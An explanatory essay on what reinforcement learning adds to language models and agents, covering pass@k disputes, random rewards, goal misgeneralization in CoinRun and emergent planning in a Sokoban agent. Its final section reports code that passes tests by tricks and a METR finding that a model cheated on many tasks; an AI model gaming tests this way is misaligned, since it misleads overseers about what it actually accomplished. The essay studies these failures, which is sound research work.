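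However, a score of zero doesn't show that the model has no chance of solving the problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If training cut a model's success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts would fall from 92% to 2.5%, and the ability would seem to have disappeared. An ability would seem new if training raised its success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

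*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that guessing creates the opposite error, because any answer with some chance of appearing will appear given enough attempts. Each AIME problem has a thousand possible answers, so a model that guessed blindly would get a given problem right 23% of the time with 256 attempts and 64% with 1,024. The effect is much stronger on multiple-choice questions, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves them out of its pass@k tests.

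Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems in a set of school word problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had correct reasoning. On the AIME, the same was true for five out of six. Guessing therefore can't explain most of the base model's successes on these problems, but the samples are small. Programming is also a useful check because passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard.

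Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed a measure called CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if another language model approves the reasoning. They reported that reward-trained models kept their lead on this measure. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested whether the judging models detect bad reasoning by changing a number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, without changing the final answer.

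The three judges approved 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the damaged ones. One wrong number in a long solution is easy to miss and may not ruin the argument. But approval also barely changed when Taşaltı and colleagues deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and kept the answer. A model's approval is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning, so the dispute lacks a reliable automatic way to exclude guesses.

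### Problems the base model never solved

Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics benchmarks where it was already strong, scores with many attempts allowed per problem stayed level or fell, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

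The training relied on more than pass-or-fail rewards. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes the same kind of prolonged training, lists 37,000 logic puzzles with partial credit. The starting model had also learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Imitation can add abilities, which prolonged reward training may then have made usable on new puzzles. A small model can also fail an unfamiliar puzzle because it gets the answer format wrong, so a score that rises from zero doesn't always mean the model has learned a new way to reason.

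Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a small programming language for Manufactoria, an old puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. No model could have seen this language in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any robot whose tape contains a particular sequence of colours.

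Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. These 12,800 failures suggest that its average success rate was probably below 0.03%, a much tighter limit than 128 failures at one puzzle would give. The model did not improve when trained with ordinary GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded it for the share of tests its program passed, and after about 100 steps they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about another 450 steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

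This is strong evidence that reward training can make a model use a method it practically never used before. Partial credit improved the model until it occasionally produced complete solutions. Each training step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would give at least one success in about half of the steps. But the puzzles in this family all require much the same strategy, so the model needed to discover only one. In separate tests, models that learned to write simulations of bouncing balls could often handle harder versions and new combinations of familiar features, but they mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

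Wang and colleagues studied how known skills combine. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If its success rate on each step rises to 70%, that probability rises to $0.7^5$, or about 17%. The model then sometimes solves a problem it almost always failed before, without having learned any new step.

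They tested this with four artificial systems of algebra. The models trained only on single operations, then had to solve problems with two to five operations in a row. The product of a model's success rates on the individual steps predicted its success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Training also worsened performance on some problems, including some single operations.

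Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability because they define capability by whether a model can realistically solve the problem. They treat a success rate below about 2.3% as effectively zero, since a model with a lower rate could easily fail 128 times in a row. But a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Whether the same improvement counts as a new ability or as sharpening therefore depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

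*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary reward training with a version that included a little teaching. In each of three rounds, a teacher model wrote solutions to 20 problems that the student model rarely or never solved, and the student was trained to imitate them before reward training. Across five starting models, ordinary reward training lowered the average score at 256 attempts by 0.5 points, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8. As with the hints from human solutions, a small amount of outside knowledge gave the model successes to learn from, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward alone.

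### When random rewards raise the score

If reward training mainly brings out what a model can already do, even an uninformative reward might help. Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding it for matching wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards, and some got worse.

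The Qwen model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, and it performed better when it did, even though it couldn't run the code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90%. Training had made a useful existing behavior more common, and models without this behavior had nothing similar to amplify.

On average, random rewards push the probability of an answer up as often as down, so the rewards alone do not explain why training favours some habits. Shao and colleagues attributed this to the limit that GRPO places on each update, which typically stops a token's probability from rising by more than about 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, whereas for a token at 90% the limit would be 108%, so it never applies. Likely tokens therefore have more room to rise, and the model drifts towards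 what it already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

Other researchers later questioned what the scores measured. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in about 55% of cases, compared with about 4% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the Qwen model had probably seen many of the problems in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu pointed out that several similar papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had reported lower starting scores than the same models achieved in other evaluations. Part of the apparent gain could therefore come from learning to present answers in the expected format.

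These criticisms make the experiment poor evidence about mathematical reasoning, but they support the conclusion that a higher score after reward training doesn't necessarily mean the model learned anything from the reward. They also affect the pass@k dispute. Yue and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models and included MATH500, so some of the base models' successes after many attempts may have been recalled answers. Contamination of Qwen can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama-3.1-8B showed the same crossing.

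### How much of the model changes

Another approach is to measure how much training changes the model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) compared the parameters of ten models before and after training with seven algorithms. Only 5% to 30% of the parameters had changed. When they repeated the training and updated only those parameters, they got a model with nearly the same performance and weights.

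Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Many models store their parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A parameter of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00003 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate of one millionth, that takes about 30 steps in the same direction, so training may move many parameters without changing their stored values. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal reported in *RL's Razor* (2025) that the sparsity disappeared when they trained with 32-bit numbers, while performance stayed the same.

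*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, measured how much capacity the learner needs. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. In the smallest version, the addition is the product of two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$W'x = Wx + b\,(a^\top x)$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of about 17 million. In reward training on mathematics problems, even this version matched the scores of full training. Schulman and colleagues attribute the result to how little information the rewards carry. With 10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each and at most one bit per attempt, training provides up to 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information.

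A small adapter, or a change to only a few parameters, can still greatly change how a model behaves. In the formula, the list $a$ determines which inputs trigger the change, and $b$ determines what the change does. If $b$ is large, the layer's output can change completely for those inputs, and later layers build on that output.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change in outputs instead. They compared reward training with imitation of supplied answers, and found that at the same level of skill on a new task, the reward-trained models had forgotten less of what they could do before. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the base model's. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

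$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Reward training learns from the model's own attempts, so it tends to find a successful policy close to the one it started with. Shenfeld and colleagues proved this for pass-or-fail rewards under idealised conditions. In a small image-labelling task, they constructed imitation data that kept the model as close as possible to its starting point, and the model forgot even less than it did with reward training. Reward training therefore seems to reduce forgetting by keeping the model close to its starting point, which other training methods could also do.

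But a model can stay close by this measure and still perform very differently. If a base model solves a problem with probability $p$, the nearest policy that always solves it makes each correct answer $1/p$ times as likely, so the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. Going from a success rate of one in a thousand to certain success therefore requires a divergence of only 6.9, or about 0.007 per token in an answer of 1,000 tokens. The divergence is also averaged only over the prompts used to measure it, so it reveals little about behaviour on others.

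Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much changing a few tokens can improve a base model's answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. Replacing only about 4% of the tokens this way raised the base model's score to 18.4%.

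Each substitution also affected the rest of the answer, because the base model continued from the new text. Its answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the trained model's. Starting every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised the score to 13.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening directly. They used a sampling method that aims to raise the probability of each of the base model's answers to the fourth power and rescale the results, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This raised the score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reward training, and gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. The method is approximate and produced more repetitive text on long answers, which may have lowered its scores. Still, sharpening doesn't help when the most likely answer is wrong,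 whereas the reward favours correct answers even when they are rare.

With 256 attempts each, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. However, the substitution method has to run two models at every token. The results suggest that most of the accuracy gained from reward training is possible without the loss of variety that accompanies it.

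## How much freedom over the solution does reinforcement learning leave?

Implementation freedom is the extent to which the solutions that training could produce differ in behaviour and inner workings. Predicting what a trained system will do in a new situation requires some idea of how much of this freedom there is. A reward for a correct answer, or for reaching a charging dock, is compatible with every method that succeeds. A language model trained on pass-or-fail marks is still likely to settle on a narrower range of solutions, because it tends to stay close to its base model.

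The argument about it turns on two sets of policies. The permitted solutions are all the policies that score well on the reward, which for some small tolerance $\epsilon$ means

$$\mathcal{P} = \{\pi : J(\pi) \ge J^\star - \epsilon\}$$

where $J^\star$ is the best possible expected return. The reachable solutions are the permitted ones that a given training process can find with a feasible amount of computation. The reward and the environment determine the first set. The second also depends on the algorithm, the starting network and any other help the learner gets.

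### A robot, a mountain and a search that never ends

In *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?*, Leong (2024) asked readers of the online forum LessWrong whether developers should use as little reinforcement learning as possible. Forum member porby replied with an argument about how much freedom a reward leaves over the solution.

A two-legged robot in a simulator might get a reward only if it climbs a mountain 15 km to the east. At an ordinary walking pace, the trip takes about three hours, or more than 200,000 decisions at 20 per second. Any behavior that ends on the summit earns the reward. The robot could walk, crawl, roll, or exploit an error in the simulated physics that throws it across the map. If training somehow succeeded, porby sees little reason to expect anything like a human gait. A reward that scored the position of every toe at every step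 would allow far fewer solutions.

But training with the distant reward would fail, because a robot that starts with random movements falls over within seconds and would never reach the summit by chance. According to porby, almost no feasible optimiser could find even one of the many permitted solutions without help from the environment, shaping or some other source.

If unguided search fails, then every impressive result with a sparse reward had guidance, often a great deal of it, which steered the search towards some solutions. Practical reinforcement learning therefore leaves much less freedom over the solution than the reward alone would suggest. This leads porby to conclude that the extra uncertainty usually doesn't justify avoiding the method, though developers should be careful about what they reinforce. A learner trained on a fixed set of recordings has even less freedom, because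 it can't try anything new.

To illustrate full freedom over the solution, porby imagines a computer with unlimited power that tries every possible policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This search needs no guidance, and nothing would keep it away from strange solutions. It is far beyond any real machine, since even a small network with a million 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, a number with about 4.8 million digits. Real training methods lie somewhere between this search and supervised learning, where every output has a right answer, and porby places even MuZero nearer the supervised end.

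### Structured enough to work, open enough to surprise

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed that an extremely structured learner will work and be fairly predictable, and that an extremely unstructured one will fail. But he thought a learner between these extremes can have enough structure to succeed and enough freedom to find solutions that its designers never imagined.

One of his examples is MuZero, which plans with a model it has learned. Nobody can work out from its source code which chess strategies it will use after training, except that they will probably be ones that win. His other example is human civilisation. Someone who knew the architecture of the brain and the drives that shape its learning could not have deduced that people would build nuclear weapons.

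Byrnes also thought the claim about unguided search clearly holds only for techniques known today. Future systems might learn good world models automatically, or work out their own intermediate rewards for any goal. They could then solve hard problems in unexpected ways without anyone guiding them by hand.

In reply, porby counted such techniques as guidance too, because a search that follows a strong model's suggestions is still far from trying everything. On MuZero, porby distinguished the strategies a system will use from the scope of its optimisation. An observer can be unable to predict any of a program's moves and still be confident that, if it was trained on board games, it won't develop plans about the outside world.

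By the end, Byrnes and porby agreed on a good deal. Byrnes argued that a learner could be structured enough to work and still surprise its designers, and porby did not disagree. Both accepted that MuZero finds strategies nobody foresaw. Porby thought that improved versions of it, working in general and open-ended environments, would be more worrying than the mild reward training that developers were then applying to chatbots. They put different weight on the label "reinforcement learning". Porby thought that risk depends less on whether a method counts as reinforcement learning than on how much room its optimiser has. Byrnes thought the label was informative, because a learner that is never given the right answers has to explore, which makes its behaviour harder to predict.

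MuZero supports porby's argument less than it seems to. Its behaviour stays within chess because its environment accepts only chess moves, not because of the search and learned model that guided it and made training feasible. A system with equally good guidance would have no such limit in an environment that includes computers, money and people. Byrnes made much the same point about learners that can model any part of the world, including themselves.

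### If everything that works counts as structure

The claim that learning from sparse rewards requires structure is hard to test. If a learner succeeds without shaping, demonstrations or pretraining, a defender of the claim can answer that its environment was regular, that its network suited the task, or that it had learned a world model. The last answer is almost always available. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use the term for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing a model of the world. Every successful learner has a policy, so if the policy counts as structure, no result could contradict the claim, and the claim can't help predict whether the next training run will work.

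Predicting whether reinforcement learning will work requires a measure of structure that doesn't depend on whether training succeeded. The simplest is the base success rate, or how often the starting policy earns the reward. We can estimate it before training and predict that learning will stall if the expected number of successes during training is well below one. The factory puzzles of Sun and colleagues fit this prediction. Their model almost never solved one, and ordinary reward training made no progress without partial credit.

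The robot arm that Liu, Tang and Eysenbach trained with a single goal is an exception. Their learner put the lid on the box even though random play never did.

The effective horizon, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, is roughly how many steps a learner has to look ahead before the results of random play reveal the best action. It doesn't predict how every algorithm will perform either. Anyone who can simulate the task can compute it without running the learning algorithm. For the combination lock it is close to the full 20 steps, because random play after any shorter lookahead almost never opens the lock. This correctly predicts failure for learners that explore at random, but R-MAX opens the same lock quickly because it records which actions it has tried in each state.

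These cases are consistent with the narrow claim that learners that explore more or less at random, and learn only from the reward, need a reasonable base success rate or a short effective horizon. The claim extends to R-MAX and the robot arm only if recognisable states and the arm's critic count as structure. Counting them is fair because removing them makes a difference. Without recognisable states, the lock becomes the worst-case tree, and learning slowed greatly when Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the critic's compressed representations with a table. Tests like these can show that a particular learner depended on a particular kind of help, but not that every future learner will need help of a kind that limits its solutions.

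### Does guidance narrow the solutions?

When a learner can't find any solution, its set of reachable solutions is empty, so the first guidance that works can only enlarge it. The claim that guidance narrows the outcome therefore compares the reachable solutions with all the permitted ones, which no real training process could have searched. Further guidance may narrow or widen the reachable set, depending on what it specifies.

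Suppose the charging dock is ten cells east and ten cells north of the robot on an open grid. The robot can move in four directions, has 20 steps, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the dock. It has to take ten steps east and ten north in some order, so there are

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

successful routes. A robot that moves at random takes one of them about once in six million episodes.

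A designer could add potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises as the robot gets closer to the dock. A value-based learner would then find the dock quickly, but all 184,756 routes would still be equally good, because this kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. It affects only which of those policies a training run is likely to reach. If the designer instead painted one route on the floor and added a bonus for every step along it, the reward would be just as dense, but there would be only one best route.

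In the comparison between the mountain and the toes, one reward comes much less often than the other and also specifies much less about how to move. A reward can have one of these properties without the other. The combination lock has a far sparser reward than the grid, yet only one sequence of actions opens it. The score in CoastRunners was fairly dense, but the boat still found an unintended solution. To predict a system's behaviour, a designer should therefore consider which behaviours the feedback distinguishes as well as how often it arrives.

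The structure that makes learning feasible varies in how much it settles the method in advance. Demonstrations specify more than a distance does, since they show particular methods. The robot arm's critic specified very little, and some training runs learned to flick the block across its bin while others learned to lift it. Search can even find moves that neither the designer nor the untrained network would have chosen.

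### The coin at the end of the level

Feedback can also leave open which goal the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The researchers trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

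They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. During training, going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward, so the agent could have learned either. It consistently learned to go right when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds.

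The agent did pick up the coin somewhat more often than it would have by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, found a similarly small advantage of 3.63% in its own test. It explains that a trained agent may come across more coins simply because it avoids monsters and lava and doesn't get stuck.

A denser reward, such as a bonus for getting closer to the coin, would probably have sped up learning without determining which goal the agent learned. Almost every step towards the coin in the training levels was also a step towards the right-hand end, so the bonus would have rewarded both goals equally. In an earlier post, porby had acknowledged that dense feedback constrains behaviour much less in situations unlike the training data.

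When 2% of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, the agent learned to pursue the coin far more reliably. An agent that always went right would have lost at most 2% of the available reward by missing the coin in those levels, so a small difference in return was enough to change the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent that had seen the coin only in the rightmost fifth of each level during training could find it anywhere.

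The extra variety doesn't have to come with rewards. In the follow-up, an agent learned to go for the coin after further training, without reward information, on levels where the coin had moved. The training method was designed to detect when a goal could mean more than one thing.

More variety was necessary in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

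### Which goal does training pick?

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn the easier goals, either because those goals depend on simpler features or because the agents achieve them more often. The second reason applies directly to sparse rewards.

In another of their games, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers gave the agent levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. Picking up keys happens more often than opening chests, which may be why the agent learned to pursue keys.

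If that explanation is right, any more frequent event that usually precedes success can guide a learner whose reward is sparse. The event acts much like a shaping reward, except that no designer chose it. This supports the view that successful learning relies on guidance, but also shows that the guidance can lead the learner to the wrong goal.

Even the parts of one agent can learn different goals. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but its policy learned to go right, and its critic, which estimates returns, learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. It gave much higher values near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the policy was also heading for the wall, they made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate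 peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the policy carried on through it in all 114 cases where the agent got that far.

These agents are small networks that learned from scratch in simple games, and nobody knows how often the same thing happens in larger systems. The experiments didn't compare sparse with dense rewards. They do show that training can produce the same wrong result every time. Low implementation freedom makes a system easier to predict for someone who has seen the results of earlier training, but it doesn't make the system do what the designer intended.

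### A planner that nobody built

Two systems can behave identically but work differently inside. One could follow a long list of learned reactions while the other works out a plan, and their behaviour might differ only in unfamiliar situations. Most training rewards depend only on behaviour, so they can't distinguish the two directly.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internal workings of an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was model-free, had no built-in search procedure, and was trained for 250 million steps.

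The network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to use these numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to work out a solution by itself. They did much better than probes that used only the contents of the square, so the network must have represented its future moves.

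These representations looked like plans, forming connected paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the paths became more accurate, as one would expect if it was using the time to search. In some levels, the agent first represented a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one after the direct route turned out to be blocked.

A representation could still be a by-product with no effect on behaviour. To test this, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's numbers so that they represented the long route. If the representation guides the agent, the agent should now choose the long route. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box it could push. As a control, the researchers made changes of the same size in random directions.

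| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Same, random change | Box takes the long route | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes gave widely varying results, but the learned directions worked much better in every layer. The agent therefore acted on its internal plans.

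The agent also planned differently from MuZero, which searches forward. It appeared to extend several paths at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The reward didn't specify this procedure, and the designers hadn't programmed it.

However, the architecture probably made this search easier to learn. The network's layers share the board's layout, and the network processes each position three times before it moves, which suits a search that spreads from square to square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Their study supports Byrnes on one point: the structure that helped a learner succeed still left room for an inner procedure that differed from the usual designs.

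### What every general agent has to know

The inner workings of very capable agents can differ only within limits. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its architecture and training.

Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can always get from any state to any other and the rules don't change. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Someone who can only give the agent goals and see what it does can then calculate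 an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot must turn left or right before pushing it 100 times. Turning left is a bet that the door will open at most 50 times, and turning right is a bet that it will open more than 50 times. A capable robot turns right. If the limit is 90 instead of 50, it turns left. By raising the limit one at a time and noting when the robot switches from right to left, an observer finds that the door opens about 70% of the time. Nobody has to push the door to learn this, because the robot's policy must already contain the information for it to choose well.

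For the same probability of 70%, a maximum of 101 sub-goals and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. With 10,001 sub-goals this bound falls to 0.007, so agents that can handle longer tasks must have more accurate models. Their models can still be inaccurate for rare events. For a transition that happens one time in a thousand, the bound at 101 sub-goals is about 0.005, nearly five times the transition's probability.

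Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that don't meet the theorem's conditions. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the estimates were accurate on average. The estimates also improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

Not all agents need a world model. A second theorem shows that an agent that cares only about the result of its next action can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the probabilities. The first theorem also assumes an agent that can pursue many different goals on request. A policy that opens the combination lock is only a list of 20 actions, and nobody could reconstruct the rules of the environment from that list. Sparse-reward training on a single task therefore doesn't have to produce a world model, although it may.

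The original proof also assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act partly at random, the result requires $\delta$ to be below one half, and the estimates are less precise. Cifuentes also shows that the result holds for a less general agent that can handle goals with only two alternatives.

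The theorem constrains only what an agent knows. As Richens and colleagues point out, it proves that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't determine which goal an agent will pursue when nobody specifies one. Two agents with equally accurate models of CoinRun could pursue different goals, one going to the coin and the other to the wall.

If every sufficiently general agent contains a world model, finding one in a successful agent is no evidence that the model helped to train it. The model could instead have developed during training, as the planner in Bush and colleagues' agent did. To show that a world model guided the agent and made learning possible, researchers need evidence that the model was there early enough to help and that learning suffers without it.

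### Unintended solutions in a current model

Modern language models start with far more guidance than any of these agents. Pretraining makes many human-like solutions likely, but it can also make some unintended ones likely, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the tests can't distinguish such code from a correct solution, both receive the same reward.

Suppose a base model solves a programming task as intended in 2% of attempts and passes the tests with a trick in 0.5%. Of all policies that always pass, the one closest to the base model would keep this four-to-one ratio, so a fifth of its passes would be tricks. On a harder task, the model might find the intended solution in only 0.01% of attempts but still pass with the trick in 0.5%. Then 98% of the passes would be tricks. Under these assumptions, the rarer the intended solution is, the more the reward reinforces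 the trick. Keeping the policy close to the base model doesn't prevent this if the base model already uses the trick in some attempts.

Some evidence suggests that a current model often finds unintended solutions. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In a post of June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust, but the gap is so large that the model must have cheated on enough tasks to change the estimate greatly. The structure that went into its training therefore did not rule out unintended solutions.

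We can't tell from the figures where the cheating came from. Reward training may have reinforced it, but the model could also have learned it from pretraining data, or worked it out during the test from the instructions and files it was given. Separating these causes would require comparing how often the same model cheats on the same tasks before and after reward training.
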